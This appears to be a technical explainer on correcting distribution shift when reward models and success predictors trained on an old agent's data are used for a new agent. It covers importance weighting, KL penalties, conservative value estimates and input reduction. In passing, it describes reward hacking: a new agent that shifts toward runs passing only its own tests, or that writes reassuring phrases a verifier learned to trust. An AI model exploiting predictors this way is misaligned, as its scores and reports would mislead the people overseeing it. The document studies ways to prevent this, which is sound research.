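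$$\pi_\eta(\tau) \propto \pi_A(\tau)^{1-\eta}\,\pi_B(\tau)^{\eta}$$

In the example with the tests, an exponent of η = 0.5 raises the effective share from 61% to 80%, but the weighted data then represent an agent that runs the tests 75% of the time, not 90% like the new agent. A predictor trained on these data suits an agent the company will never release. Mohajer Hamidi and colleagues use the data to choose an exponent that gives a target effective sample size. Their method outperformed strong alternatives on mathematics problems when the rollouts came from a very outdated policy.

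Developers can also cap the largest weights. *RAPID* (2025), a training method for small language models, uses a cap because the ratios for individual tokens otherwise multiply into enormous weights for whole answers. *PipelineRL* (2025) describes capping as normal practice in reinforcement learning. A cap introduces bias too, since it reduces the influence of the runs most typical of B.

### Reweighting a reward model

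If a reward model can't fit human judgement exactly, more of agent A's data won't make it right for agent B. Suppose the quality of a patch rises with its length up to 50 lines and falls after that, but the reward model can only learn a straight line. Most of A's patches are shorter than 50 lines, so the best line for them slopes upwards, and more of A's patches only make the estimate of that slope more precise. If B writes patches of 50 to 100 lines, the best line for B slopes downwards. Giving enough weight to A's few long patches would make the reward model's line slope downwards too.

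In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama make this argument in general. Write $\theta_A$ for the parameters that fit human preferences best on A's outputs and $\theta_B$ for those that fit best on B's. Unlimited data from A leads to $\theta_A$, and by definition

$$L_B(\theta_A) \ge L_B(\theta_B)$$

The gap doesn't shrink as the data grow. If the model could represent human judgement exactly, one set of parameters would be best for both agents, and unlimited data from A would be enough wherever A's outputs cover B's.

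Weighting the old comparisons leads to $\theta_B$ instead. A comparison involves two outputs for the same prompt, so its weight is the product of their two ratios. The guarantee for a finite sample is looser than the ordinary one by a factor of W, the largest possible weight, so keeping the same guarantee takes about W² times as many comparisons.

Retraining the reward model after every policy update would be too slow, so Ackermann and colleagues work in stages:

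1. A reward model trains on comparisons of the original policy's outputs, and the policy trains on its scores for 100,000 samples.
2. The same comparisons get new weights, based on how likely the current policy is to produce each output.
3. A new reward model trains on the weighted comparisons.
4. The policy trains on the new scores, with a penalty for moving away from where it was at the start of the stage instead of from the original policy.

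The experiments covered summarizing Reddit posts and a chatbot task with short texts. An 8-billion-parameter reward model, instead of people, labeled the comparisons and judged the results. The table shows how often the reward model preferred the trained model's output to the dataset's reference answer.

| Task and model | Standard training | Three stages with reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 73.6% |
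| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Chat, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 69.5% |

The staged method did better in every comparison, though only the first row is an average over several random seeds. The 28-point gain for Pythia 2.8B is partly due to a poor baseline, because a simpler method that trains directly on the preferences reached 64.8%. With GPT-4.1 nano as labeller and judge, the win rate for summaries rose from 57.0% to 70.4%. The extra stages increased training time from 549 to 653 minutes.

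It is much less clear that the weights caused the gains, because in a test with one seed, most of the improvement came without reweighting. Standard training won 59.6% of comparisons, and moving the penalty's reference point while keeping the old reward model raised this to 67.5%. The full method reached 68.6% with two stages and 71.7% with three.

The weights were also almost equal. Ackermann and colleagues raised them to the power η = 0.001, so a comparison with a weight of a million counts 1.4% more than one with a weight of 1, and a second adjustment narrowed the range further. Exponents from 0.001 to 0.03 gave win rates between 70.0% and 74.4%, with no trend. The reported tests don't include a reward model retrained with equal weights, so they don't show how much the weights contribute.

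### What weights leave uncorrected

Reweighting can't add outputs that A almost never produced. Language models give every text some probability, so the ratio always exists, but the sample may not include the outputs that need weighting. Suppose B rewrites an entire module in half its runs and A does so once in a million. A's 1,000 rollouts almost certainly include no such run. The others all have a weight of about 0.5, so the effective sample size is near 1,000 even though the data lack half of B's behaviour. The company should check the average weight as well as the effective sample size, because the average should be close to 1 and here it is about 0.5.

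Weighting the states also doesn't correct for label change. The derivation for the reward model assumes that people would judge the same pair of outputs the same way for both agents, so the probability that they prefer one output to the other cancels. A success predictor doesn't meet this assumption. If B reaches the state "bug found but not fixed" twice as often as A, the state gets twice the weight, but its recorded outcomes still average A's 40% instead of B's 80%.

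Weights that cover the whole run, including the actions after that state, can correct part of this. Suppose A next runs the tests in half of its runs, and succeeds in 60% of those and 20% of the rest. If B runs the tests 90% of the time, weighting A's runs with tests by 1.8 and those without by 0.2 raises the average outcome from 40% to 56%. The other 24 points come from fixes that A never writes, so no weighting of A's data can recover them. Whole-run weights also vary more than weights for the earlier actions alone, which further reduces the effective sample size.

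### Keeping the new agent close to the old one

If the company can't correct the predictor for B, it can train B to stay where the predictor works. The usual method subtracts a KL penalty from the reward:

$$\hat r(\tau) - \frac{1}{\lambda}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_B \,\|\, \pi_A)$$

A large λ means a weak penalty. The exponential formula given earlier for reinforcement learning describes the ideal result. In the earlier example, with λ = 10, the overrated runs that passed only the agent's own tests grew from 1% to 80% of the total, and the success rate fell to 14%. With λ = 2, their share would rise only to 3%, and the success rate would stay at 29%.

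The penalty prevents the collapse, but it restrains good changes just as strongly. Suppose another 1% of A's runs reproduce the bug before fixing it, and the predictor correctly gives them a 90% chance of success. These runs score as high as the overrated ones, so λ = 2 also limits this useful habit to about 3% of runs. Ackermann and colleagues found that tuning the penalty's strength improved standard training, but their staged method still did better.

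Early stopping limits the distance by ending training before the agent has moved too far. With the invented values used earlier, the formula from the 2022 experiments on overoptimisation puts the peak true score at 20 nats. Stopping at 5 nats still gives 85% of the best possible gain, while going on to 80 nats leaves only 61%. For these values, stopping too early loses less of the gain than stopping too late. The predicted score doesn't show where the peak is, so the company needs either a few true outcomes to find it or a distance limit set in advance.

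### Cautious value estimates

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy only on recorded data, without running it. Many of its methods train the policy to prefer actions that a value function rates highly. The value function's estimate for each action builds on its estimate for the action the new policy would take next, which can be one that does not appear in the data. If the value function overrates that next action, the policy learns to choose it, and the error spreads to the estimates for the states that lead there.

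Brandfonbrener and colleagues describe the mechanism by treating the error ε at each state and action as a hidden extra reward. If the errors stay the same from round to round, the estimate is

$$\hat Q^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) + \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, \varepsilon(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

Each round of training makes the policy better at collecting this extra reward, which tends to be largest where there is little data. New data would correct the errors, but an offline method keeps reusing the same data.

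Conservative Q-learning (CQL), which Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2020, makes the estimates deliberately low for unfamiliar actions. It adds a term to the usual loss, with a strength $\alpha_0$:

$$\alpha_0\, \mathbb{E}_{s}\left[\log \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)} - \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \text{data}}\big[Q(s,a)\big]\right]$$

Suppose A always ran the tests in some state, with an estimated value of 0.5, and the network assigns 0.9 to rewriting the function, which A never tried. The added term pushes the value of rewriting down and the value of running the tests up, until the usual loss balances it. The new policy is then less likely to choose an action that isn't in the data. If rewriting was the better choice, the policy won't learn that.

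Brandfonbrener and colleagues found that a simpler cautious method often works better. They estimated values only for the policy that made the data, then used those values to improve the policy once. On data from a moderately skilled policy for a simulated hopping robot, this scored 83.3, compared with 54.2 for their method that repeatedly updated both the values and the policy. On data from random actions by a simulated running robot, the single update scored only 6.9, compared with 16.3 for repeated updates and 35.4 for the best earlier method. Random data cover more actions, so the value estimates are more reliable, and a single update improves a random policy only a little.

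### Moving from old data to new

Caution is most useful just before new data arrive. In *Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning via Balanced Replay and Pessimistic Q-Ensemble*, Lee, Seo and colleagues (2021) trained simulated robots on recorded data with conservative Q-learning (CQL), then let them keep learning by acting. When a running robot learned only from its new experience, its average return fell from about 4,500 to below 3,000 because its value estimates were wrong in the new states. When it sampled uniformly from the combined old and new data, it kept its skill but improved slowly because the old data far outnumbered the new.

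Lee and colleagues therefore sampled old steps more often if they resembled the new ones. They trained a network on samples of old and new data to estimate how much more common each state and action had become. This ratio is an importance weight for single steps, and estimating it doesn't require logged probabilities. The company can get a similar weight for each state from the classifier that tells A's states from B's. If the classifier trains on equal numbers of each and gives a probability c that a state came from B, the state's weight is c/(1 − c). The company needs some of B's runs for this, but not their outcomes.

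The robot soon stopped using most of the old data when it came from random actions, but kept sampling it throughout when it included expert runs. A's runs should therefore stay useful to the company for longer if A was already good at the task.

The initial value estimates mattered too. In one experiment, Lee and colleagues gave the same starting policy either cautious or ordinary estimates. On data from skilled policies, the robot with ordinary estimates lost everything it had learned, and its average return fell to zero at one point. On random data, the cautious and ordinary estimates worked about equally well.

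But continuing to restrict the policy throughout the new training can hurt performance. On tasks with random data, two methods that did this performed worse than an agent that learned from scratch. Lee and colleagues averaged the estimates of five cautiously trained agents and then dropped the penalty, so the caution faded as new data came in. In most tasks, their method learned faster and ended with better results than the alternatives. These results all come from simulated robots, so they are weak evidence of how quickly a language-model agent could do the same.

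### Inputs that depend less on the agent

A predictor can fail on B because it learned a pattern that A's habits created. *Influence-Augmented Local Simulators* (Suau, He and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from traffic control. An agent controls the lights at one intersection, and a predictor estimates whether a car is about to enter from each road. Under a poor policy, traffic jams are common. When the lights turn green, the queue moves forward and a new car enters three steps later. The predictor can therefore learn that a car always enters three steps after a green light. Once the agent improves and the queues disappear, that rule no longer works.

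Suau and colleagues fix this by removing the lights from the input and giving the predictor only the positions of the cars on the incoming roads. This is safe if the target u is independent of the rest of the recorded history l once the remaining inputs d are known. They prove that the right prediction for a given d is then the same for every policy that acts on its local history, so there is no label change.

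Their Proposition 1 adds that the smaller input also reduces covariate shift, or at least never increases it. For a collecting policy $\pi_0$ and any later policy π,

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(P^{\pi_0}(d,u)\,\|\,P^{\pi}(d,u)\big) \le \mathrm{KL}\big(P^{\pi_0}(l,u)\,\|\,P^{\pi}(l,u)\big)$$

The correct prediction for a given input is the same under both policies, so only the distribution of inputs can differ. Removing a variable can't make the two distributions easier to tell apart. If the agent's actions have no effect on d, both policies produce the same distribution of data and there is no shift.

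The full history also meets the condition for a stable prediction, so with unlimited data and a large enough network, nothing would need to be removed from the input. The smaller input matters because a real network may learn an easy shortcut from the full history. In the traffic experiment, agents trained with this predictor and a small simulator did as well as agents trained on the whole road network, in about a third of the time. But the predictor always received the smaller input, so the experiment doesn't show how much worse the full history would have been.

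The company could use the same idea to judge finished repairs. Suppose A writes "this should work" only after the tests pass, while B writes it every time. A verifier that reads the whole transcript may learn to trust the phrase. A verifier that reads only the task and the final code, which determine whether the repair is correct, can't learn this shortcut. But it loses real evidence, such as test output from earlier in the run, and may be less accurate on A.

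Removing too much from the input brings label change back, as in the earlier example of a package that only B installs. The company therefore has to know what determines the label before it removes anything. No choice of inputs can remove label change for a success predictor that reads unfinished runs.

### Choosing a remedy

New outcomes from B are more useful than any of these corrections because they show which states B reaches and what happens there. The company should start at the top of this table and choose the first row it has the resources for, adding methods from lower rows where they fit.

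| What the company has | What it can do | What this corrects | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A checker for B's runs | run B, label a sample, then recalibrate or retrain | new states and changed outcomes | the cost of running B |
| A labelling budget but no checker | have people judge B's outputs, including the highest-scored ones, and retrain the reward model | overrated behaviour | people make mistakes that B can exploit |
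| An expert who can act in B's states | train an imitator on the expert's actions there | missing examples of recovery | the expert may also do badly in unfamiliar states |
| A's logged probabilities | reweight A's runs, after checking the effective sample size and the average weight | changed frequencies of familiar behaviour | long runs, and behaviour A never showed |
| Unlabelled runs by B, without A's probabilities | estimate the weights with a classifier | changed frequencies of familiar states | errors in the classifier, and states A never reached |
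| Knowledge of what determines the label | remove the other inputs | patterns that came from A's habits | lost information; no help with unfinished runs |
| Only A's labelled runs | use a KL penalty, early stopping or cautious value estimates | nothing, but B stays closer to familiar states | B improves less |
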